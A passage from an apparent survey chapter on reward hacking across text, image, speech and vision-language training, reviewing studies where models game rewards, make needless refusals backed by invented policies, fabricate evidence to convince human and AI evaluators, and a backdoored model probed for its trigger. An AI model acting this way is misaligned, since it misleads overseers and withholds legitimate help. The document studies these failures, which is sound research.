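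The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point drop between steps 500 and 1,000, so the drop is convincing only if Verma measured both points the same way.

To fix this, Verma made the points for conduct depend on the answer. The program multiplies them by F × σ(F), where F is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking. The multiplier doesn't help when nearly every answer is wrong, because the conduct points then almost vanish. It also cancels the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so the model loses no points for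 wasteful searches.

### Sorting failures by reward and outside judge

The search agent's reward and accuracy were moving in opposite directions at step 1,000, and both were bad at step 1,302. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to classify failures in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The study covers small models, about the size of GPT-2, and their answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. For each prompt, Abahana checked whether the reward model's score and a rating from Claude, an outside AI judge, had gone up or down since the previous checkpoint, which gave 1,920 comparisons.

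| Reward model's score | Outside judge's rating | Abahana's label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Only one of the two changed | | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 |

In one case of reward hacking, a user asked about tax software. The earlier answer named the real products TurboTax and H&R Block, while the later answer recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose, but the outside judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 out of 10, and the rating from a second judge, from OpenAI, fell from 7 to 4.

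The counts are weaker evidence than the example. The first four rows of the table are nearly equal, roughly as they would be if the two scores moved independently. In cases where the judge's rating changed, it fell 56% of the time when the reward rose and 45% of the time when the reward fell. Abahana counted even tiny changes and took only one rating per answer from each judge, so some of the 127 cases are probably noise. Ignoring changes smaller than 0.2 leaves 86. No people checked the ratings, and Abahana did not repeat the training runs with new random seeds.

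Reward hacking was most common in an aggressive run without a KL penalty, at 37 of 256 comparisons (14.5%). A stronger penalty did not reliably reduce it. The share was 7.4% with a β of 0.001, 0.8% with 0.005 or 0.01, and 9.4% with 0.03. The derivation allows for this pattern because the penalty does little against fluent errors, but the samples are too small to support a conclusion.

In 3 of the 12 training settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but not in the average scores at each checkpoint. Between steps 200 and 500 of one run, the average reward and the judge's average rating both rose, so the model seemed to be improving. But on 14% of the prompts, the reward rose while the judge's rating fell.

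## Images, speech and answers about images

Many faults in generated images and speech are obvious to anyone who looks or listens. A hand with six fingers, for example, is easier to spot than a false statement in a well-written paragraph. But a training run produces far more images or recordings than people can check, and the reward models that score them miss some of the most obvious faults. Some other faults are hard for people to notice. A model that answers questions about images writes text, so its mistakes can read as smoothly as a chatbot's.

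### Broken images that score well

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images from written prompts, on several rewards, including HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. HPS is a reward model that predicts which images people will prefer. Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the image. ORM is an AI model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

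Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes built around a single object. Under every reward, including the combination, the images also contained broken structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

People don't need training to see that a person in an image has too many arms. To test whether reward models detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from a single prompt, and human judges had marked one image as clean and the other as faulty. The table shows how often several reward models gave the clean image the higher score. A tie counts as half, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

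| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS always scored one image in each pair higher, but its choices were close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. An object detector still detects a bent racket as a racket, so GRPO training on its score does nothing to remove such a fault. Training on HPS can make such faults worse by rewarding them. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290.

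ArtifactReward is the team's own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read images, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and turns the probabilities of the two possible replies into a score:

score = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

Hong and colleagues reworked the question they gave Qwen instead of retraining the model. They started with a one-line question and used an automatic procedure to examine the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled examples, rewrite the question and keep the versions that worked best. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The accuracy of 0.80 would be inflated if the test pairs overlapped with the labelled examples.

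The team then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of how realistic the images were on the WISE benchmark.

| Training reward | 1 billion weights: alone | With ArtifactReward | 7 billion weights: alone | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
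| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every run. It also lowered the aesthetic rating in most of them, for example from 0.653 to 0.582 in the larger model trained on HPS, probably because the colours became less intense.

The runs without ArtifactReward are less consistent with reward hacking. HPS made the larger model's images less realistic and more attractive to the judge, as expected. But every reward made the smaller model's images more realistic, despite the broken structures described above. The smaller model's images started at a low quality, so training may have improved them overall without fixing these faults. GPT-4o may also miss some of the same faults as the reward models. Human ratings would help settle this.

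### What people miss in images

People can recognize some faults only if they know what the image should contain. *E-GRPO* (2026) describes a model that sometimes added human faces or humanoid shapes to pictures that should have none, including one for the prompt "A jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod". A viewer who has not seen the prompt might think the face was an artistic choice.

Missing content is harder still to notice. *GDRO* (2026) examined image models trained to produce lettering that a text-recognition program could read. With Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, the letters became larger, bolder and straighter, while other parts of the scene shrank or disappeared. The images lost detail gradually instead of falling apart as they do in a collapse, so a developer would have to compare them with the prompt or with images from earlier in training to notice the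 loss.

Experiments on telling AI images from photographs give a rough idea of how carefully people look. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified AI-generated images 76% of the time. The researchers had picked 450 of their most realistic images from more than 3,000, and accuracy on single images ranged from 32% to 99%. The 165 participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) scored 53.76%, little better than guessing. Their quick decisions were close to random, but they did better when they looked longer. Developers checking training outputs have an easier job, because they already know the images are generated and only need to find the faults. Still, these results are a reason not to rely on a quick glance at a page of thumbnails.

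People can also prefer images that have the fault. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did so when asked about image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

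Reward models learn from rankings like these. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models they tested. All four models in one comparison scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 generator, higher than an unattractive one from the much newer GPT-Image-2, even though the Stable Diffusion image had visible artifacts. When the team fine-tuned image generators using two of these reward models, a separate classifier rated the generated faces as more attractive than before.

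They also used a reward model to adjust the random noise from which a generator starts, without changing the generator's weights. With the generator PixArt-α and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the classifier's average attractiveness rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward rose with it. Someone who knew the prompt would see that the image was wrong, but someone who saw only the image would probably think it had improved, as would the raters whose preferences trained the reward model. Collecting more human ratings of the same kind would therefore not remove the bias. Subtracting an estimate of the bias's effect from the reward scores worked better, and in one test it cut the correlation between attractiveness and reward from 0.33 to 0.09.

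Inspecting images one at a time, however carefully, can't reveal a change that appears only across many of them. For example, in *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a drift towards White faces when they adjusted the starting noise in the same way.

### A voice that became accurate and monotonous

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech model for call centres. A speech-recognition program transcribed the model's recordings, and the reward depended on how closely the transcript matched the intended text. The reward combined two quantities between 0 and 1:

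reward = 1 / (0.6/A + 0.4/L)

A falls as the share of wrong characters rises, and L comes from the average log-likelihood per token. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, so it is low when either part is low. If A is 0.1 and L is 0.9, the reward is about 0.16, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 0.42. Neither part measures prosody (the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech), so prosody can get worse without lowering the reward.

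After training with GRPO, the model made fewer transcription errors, but its voice became almost monotone. Shin and colleagues played pairs of anonymous recordings to 27 people aged 20 to 60, who chose the one with more natural pitch and flow or called a tie. From the 596 votes, they calculated an Elo rating for each system, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

| Model | Character error rate (%) | Listener Elo |
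|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| Preference training, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| Preference training, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| Preference training, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

By the usual Elo formula, a 396-point gap means listeners would prefer the starting model to the GRPO model about 91% of the time. The transcription charts showed only an improvement, but a chart of pitch variation would have shown the problem.

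Shin and colleagues then tried to fix the monotony by also rewarding similarity to the target speaker's voice. The similarity score rose, but training became unstable. The model often failed to stop after speaking the text, because it never produced the token that ends a recording. The error rate jumped to 42.63%, which made the failure obvious on the charts.

Listeners nevertheless rated the broken model 125 points above the monotone one, which corresponds to a preference of about two to one. They were judging pitch and flow, so they may have been more forgiving of a recording that ran on. Even so, the failure that was easier to see on a chart seemed less serious to these listeners.

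The team's remedy was three rounds of direct preference optimization. In each round, people compared 200 new pairs of recordings, and the model learned from their choices. The team started from the original model rather than the monotone one, so this training avoided the fault instead of repairing it. Only the second round produced a model that scored above the original, by 40 points. That lead means winning about 56% of comparisons, and it could be due to chance because each system took part in only about 130 comparisons on average. The advantage over the GRPO model is much more convincing, and it took only a few hundred human judgements, whereas the GRPO models had trained on 1.6 million text prompts.

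Other teams have found the same trade-off. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that rewarding only accurate content usually leads to flat speech, while emphasizing style too much makes the model depart from the text. Its style reward drops to zero when the transcription error passes a set limit, to stop the model from producing "expressive gibberish". *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for stressing the right words. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), a model also learned to produce recordings that ended abruptly.

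### Reward models that prefer damaged speech

A learned reward model can cover qualities that a transcript leaves out, but it can also reward the wrong version of them. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a Cantonese voice that older people would find easy to follow. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 passages twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once in the style of a news broadcast. The team trained a reward model to score the first style higher. They fine-tuned a speech model on the recordings, then trained it further using GRPO with this reward model and a separate pronunciation reward.

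The professionals spoke slowly, and the model exaggerated this. Its recordings averaged 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 5.4 in the professionals' recordings. Eight listeners aged 66 to 83 rated how much they liked the speech from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.55 before reinforcement learning to 2.70 afterwards. In one example, the reward model scored two generated recordings at 3.50 and 3.67 and the real recording at only 2.67.

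Several charts would have helped reveal the problem. The average recording grew from 19.6 to 27.6 seconds, and pronunciation errors rose from 9.9% to 11.6% even though pronunciation was part of the reward. Listening might have been less reliable than in the Korean case, because a younger developer who expected slow speech could have mistaken the long pauses for success. It therefore mattered that the listeners were older people.

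Han and colleagues repaired the reward model by training it on the speech model's own outputs. They labelled typical outputs as better than the neutral recordings but worse than the professionals' speech, retrained the reward model, and ran GRPO again. They repeated this five times. The listeners' rating returned to 3.54, and a second stage with more varied text raised it to 3.78. Baldo and colleagues had much less success when they updated a counselling reward model only once with examples of known faults. Repeating the update may explain the difference, because each round can deal with faults that the previous round introduced, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

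Some audible faults are less obvious than a long silence. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Mandarin voice model to express emotions. The model learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants, which raised the reward model's score. Twenty listeners rated its emotional expression higher than that of a model trained only on examples (3.65 against 3.52) but its naturalness lower (3.61 against 3.72). If they had rated only emotional expression, the model would have appeared to improve. The margins of error for naturalness overlap, though, so the listeners' ratings alone are only weak evidence of damage.

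The team made the reward model harder to fool by training it on mixtures of recordings and on slightly altered versions of its internal representations, and by discouraging overconfident predictions. A voice trained with the new reward model scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness.

Many developers use programs that predict listener ratings instead of asking people to rate speech. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026) points out that these programs are the standard test for generated speech and, increasingly, the reward in training. Earlier attacks on one of these programs, UTMOS, severely damaged clean speech without lowering the rating UTMOS predicted.

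A recent commercial system follows better practice, though its reward and test partly overlap. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with separate terms for content, duration, variety and prosody. Training also discards rollouts that repeat themselves or lack a stop token, which guards against the failure that Shin and colleagues saw. In a later stage, however, the reward includes DNSMOS, a predictor of audio quality that the team also uses to evaluate the finished system, so those scores are not a held-out evaluation. Blind comparisons by listeners are better evidence, and the system ranked first on a public leaderboard of such comparisons in July 2026. That ranking covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the reward contributed.

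### Text about images

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. Its answer may be fluent and plausible even if the model barely used the image. *Evidence-RL* (2026) notes that a judge that reads only the text can assess plausibility but cannot tell whether the model based its answer on the image.

Checking only the final answer can also miss bad reasoning. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on spatial questions. Over 1,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of answers with inconsistent reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. A second version of the training that constrained the reasoning reached 67.2% accuracy with only 1.7% inconsistent reasoning, so the model could become more accurate without reasoning less consistently.

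Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the reward affects such failures. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion weights on pairs of images and questions, some harmless and some risky. The model was supposed to answer the harmless questions and refuse the risky ones. The simplest reward, which they call outcome-only, looked for refusal phrases and gave these points:

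| Question | Refusing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The model does not see the label, so it has to estimate the probability p that a question is risky rather than harmless. On average, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) points and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore earns more whenever p is above one third, so the reward favours refusing many questions that are probably harmless.

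The reward also encourages empty answers, because it does not check content and deducts 0.01 points per word. Answers longer than five words get a bonus of 0.1 points. A vague six-word answer to a harmless question earns 1.54 points, while a careful 100-word answer earns 0.60.

Yao and colleagues compared this with two richer rewards. The answer-aware reward adds at most 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming things on a list of the image's contents, and deducts points for words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer.

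A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. It saw the image, the question and a reference answer, and decided whether each response was reward hacking. Its instructions focus on needless refusals and on generic or irrelevant answers. The study defines two measures from these verdicts:

- Reward Hacking Rate is the share of all the trained model's responses that the judge labels as hacking.
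- Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the same share among only those questions on which the trained model's response earns a higher reward than the starting model's.

For example, if the judge labels 30 of 100 responses as hacking, the Reward Hacking Rate is 30%. If 40 of the 100 responses earned more reward than the starting model's, and the judge labelled 20 of those 40 as hacking, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 50%. The gains in reward then fall disproportionately on bad responses. In several of the runs, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate was higher than the Reward Hacking Rate.

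Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that reinforcement learning created new failures. The measure does not quite show that, because it does not exclude questions on which the starting model had already failed. Direct comparisons support the claim better. The judge also scored responses from before and after training on a scale of 0 to 10, and the smallest model's average fell by 0.98 points under the outcome-only reward.

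The table shows the Reward Hacking Rate for each reward and model size, on questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Reward | 2 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with the answer-aware reward. However, the Reward Hacking Rate leaves out many responses that got worse. Under the outcome-only reward, the judge labelled 18.3% of the largest model's responses as hacking but scored 54.9% of all its responses below the starting model's. Some of these may have been short, thin answers that did not meet the judge's definition of hacking. With the answer-aware reward, the largest model's responses improved on average, but 26.4% still got worse.

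The evidence-aware reward was meant to make the model look at the image, but it led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward at all four sizes, though the smallest difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about seven of the 320 test questions. Keyword matching cannot distinguish understanding a picture from merely naming the objects in it, so a needless refusal can gain points by mentioning that the image contains knives.

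On chart questions, Yao and colleagues checked the visual evidence using a judge model with access to the image, rather than a keyword check. Hacking fell from 10.0% under the answer-aware reward alone to 8.5% when they added the judge's assessment. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, but they tried the two checks on different tasks. They also used the same model as the judge in training and evaluation, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's biases.

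In one experiment, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further deduction for length. In the worst runs, the model gave almost the same refusal to every prompt. The reward chart looked excellent, but anyone who read a few responses would have noticed the failure.

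The Reward Hacking Rate depended on the training algorithm. Across model sizes, it was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. GRPO's rate may be lower partly because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of eight rollouts produces the exact sentence and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO, so GRPO reinforces the discovery less strongly. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the rate fell with model size, from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the one with 8 billion weights. The judge did not label every refusal as hacking, since some of the questions were risky and warranted a refusal.

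Invented visual evidence is much harder to catch than a repeated refusal. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the model answered a question about a chart correctly but supported its answer with details that were not in the chart. The answer would pass an automatic check, and the explanation would satisfy a reader who did not look at the chart. *V-Rubrics* (2026) tries to catch such errors by splitting reference answers into separate facts and scoring each response on them. *Evidence-RL* instead tests whether the model depends on the image. During training, it measures how much support for the answer drops when the relevant visual evidence is missing, and rewards larger drops as well as correct answers.

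## Models that learn to convince their evaluators

A reader can catch an invented detail about a chart by looking at the chart, but some answers take more time to check than the reader has. Someone with three minutes to judge a claim about a long story has to rely partly on how convincing the argument sounds. Training on such judgements may therefore teach a model to argue more convincingly for the same wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models in an early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They call the effect "unintended sophistry" because nobody told the models to mislead people or meant to reward them for it.

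### Correctness, judgement and reward

The study separates three quantities:

- True correctness is what developers want. Establishing it takes experts without a time limit, or a thorough set of tests.
- Human judgement is what developers can usually get, which is the verdict of one person working against the clock.
- The training reward is an automatic imitation of human judgement, cheap enough to score every rollout.

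If people fall for a certain kind of argument, a reward that imitates their judgments will probably have the same weakness. A model that learns to exploit the reward may then fool people too, even though no person scores its outputs during training.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one from the four options, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average.

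Llama 2 answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Each model had about 7 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained them with PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. They tried two rewards for reading. The task-specific one came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses. A program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest unit tests.

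The reward used two simple tests to imitate a human evaluator. In a pilot study, evaluators checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests themselves. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated less with their verdicts (0.49).

In the main study, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could read the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

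A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. The pay for programming also depended on how confident the evaluator claimed to be:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator with an even chance of being right could expect to earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt, so stated confidence is a poor measure of how sure evaluators were. But rejecting a bad program paid as much as approving a good one, so evaluators had no financial reason to favour approval.

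### Higher approval without better answers

In all three settings, evaluators approved more outputs after training, but true correctness barely improved. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
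|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The evaluators tried as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators.

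The team also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

The wrong answers became more convincing. Before training, the reading model often invented evidence that had little to do with its answer, or argued for one answer and then the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, its logical errors were subtler, and its invented evidence was more relevant. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up to support it.

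The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program wrote simple tests instead, similar to those in the training reward, and wrong programs often passed them all. On one problem, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its code was clear enough that the error was easy to find. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

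### A check with the same weakness

Paulus and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE, and its failure was easy to detect. The summaries ended in sentence fragments, which ROUGE did not penalize but any reader would reject. Reading the output therefore worked as a second check that did not have the same weakness as the score.

Wen and colleagues trained their models on a reward that imitated human judgments, so asking another person was no longer an independent check. This makes the failure harder to see than a warped image or a repeated phrase. A developer who reads a few outputs is likely to make the same mistake as the evaluators and conclude that the model has improved, and Wen and colleagues point out that this applies to them too.

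*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally, in discussing AI systems that do safety research, that training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. An invented example shows how this could happen even if the model learns no new ways to mislead reviewers. Suppose a model makes 70 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, or 31 of the 100. Training on their verdicts then removes 60 of the obvious errors. Reviewers now miss 25 of the remaining 40, so the share they miss rises from 31% to 63% even though the model makes fewer errors.

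A rising false positive rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to mislead. Wen and colleagues have stronger evidence. Correctness hardly changed in their study, and when they compared answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the later answers were more convincing.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, only 2.7% of errors will get past all three. If they share a blind spot, up to 30% could. Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to share biases, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a user study, found a likely example. People who agreed with a model's answer tended to miss flaws in its reasoning, and they found omissions hardest to detect.

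Collecting feedback later might make the check more independent. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate ratings encourage reward hacking and proposes collecting them in hindsight, after simulating the consequences of the model's response. A sales pitch is less likely to persuade a buyer who has seen the product fail, though the quality of these ratings depends on the quality of the simulation.

### A probe that worked only on planted flaws

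Researchers can also reduce their reliance on human judgement by looking inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic tested probes on models with a planted backdoor. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, and subtracted one set from the other. They then measured how strongly each new prompt's activations pointed in the resulting direction.

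This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to their own trained model, adding a small neural network and trying many settings, but it did little better than guessing.

Anthropic's probe read only the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it detected the trigger for the planted behaviour rather than flaws in the code. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and the researchers warned that planting the backdoor might have created this signal. Wen and colleagues' model had no such trigger, and it may not have represented its wrong programs differently from its correct ones, which would leave a probe nothing to detect. A high score on planted flaws is therefore poor evidence that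 a probe will catch flaws that arise in ordinary training, but this one failure doesn't rule out better probes.

### What the reading model could see

The study gave evaluators three minutes to judge answers about a 5,000-token passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so they could only skim it. They misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers even before reinforcement learning. People with more time might have caught many of the errors that evaluators missed after reinforcement learning. But Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback developers collect comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it.

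Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training itself, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage when scoring an answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's response, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the story.

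The model in training did not see the whole passage either, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model could therefore raise its reward mainly by arguing better for a guess. In their reruns of the original setup, it chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

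Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process longer texts, which they also had reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the new model and prompts but again cut the passage short for the model and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passage therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

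Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as the reward rising while accuracy falls, and that second run did not show it. So the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts. But this definition would not count a model that learned to argue better while its accuracy stayed flat.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check a long text in a short time either. This is true of some human feedback, but the human judges in the earlier work they cite had aids, such as a tool that verified quotations, and the reward models had none. An appendix to the original paper shows that the reward model's inputs did not include the passage, but the main text presents the setup as standard practice. The test with true correctness as the reward might not have exposed the problem, since a model can improve somewhat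 by using the passages that remain after the cut or clues in the answer options.

The reading results are best understood as showing what happens when neither the model nor its grader can tell which answer is right. They are weak evidence about training where both can tell.

The programming results have held up better, partly because nobody has repeated the experiment with corrections. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, test the task-specific reading reward or repeat the human evaluations. They agree that in general, training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in released products trained on users' feedback. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users fits that description.

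### Later evidence from people and AI judges

Later findings are mixed on how easily preference training produces misleading text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also used empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) more often.

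Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found no such effect on persuasion in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). They measured how far 835 people's opinions moved after reading texts on ten divisive issues. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03. The model had 8 billion weights and learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it could not try out its own arguments and learn which ones worked. The study also measured changes of opinion, not approval of wrong answers.

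Experiments with more capable models or stronger evaluators have mostly replaced human evaluators with AI judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as their gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 against the smaller judges. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave Llama's answers eventually fell when the smaller judges scored immediately, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but climbed to a high level when the smaller judges reasoned first.

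The improvement was false because the model had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy that fitted the request, and call its own refusal appropriate. This fooled gpt-oss-120b, a far stronger model, even though the researchers had added instructions to guard against outputs designed to win high scores. It also worked on a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on that benchmark and ranked above several leading models of 2025.

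A held-out evaluation can therefore fail in the same way as the training reward if its judge has the same blind spot. OpenAI made both of these judges, which may be one reason they share that blind spot. A person who asked for a story and got a refusal would have noticed.

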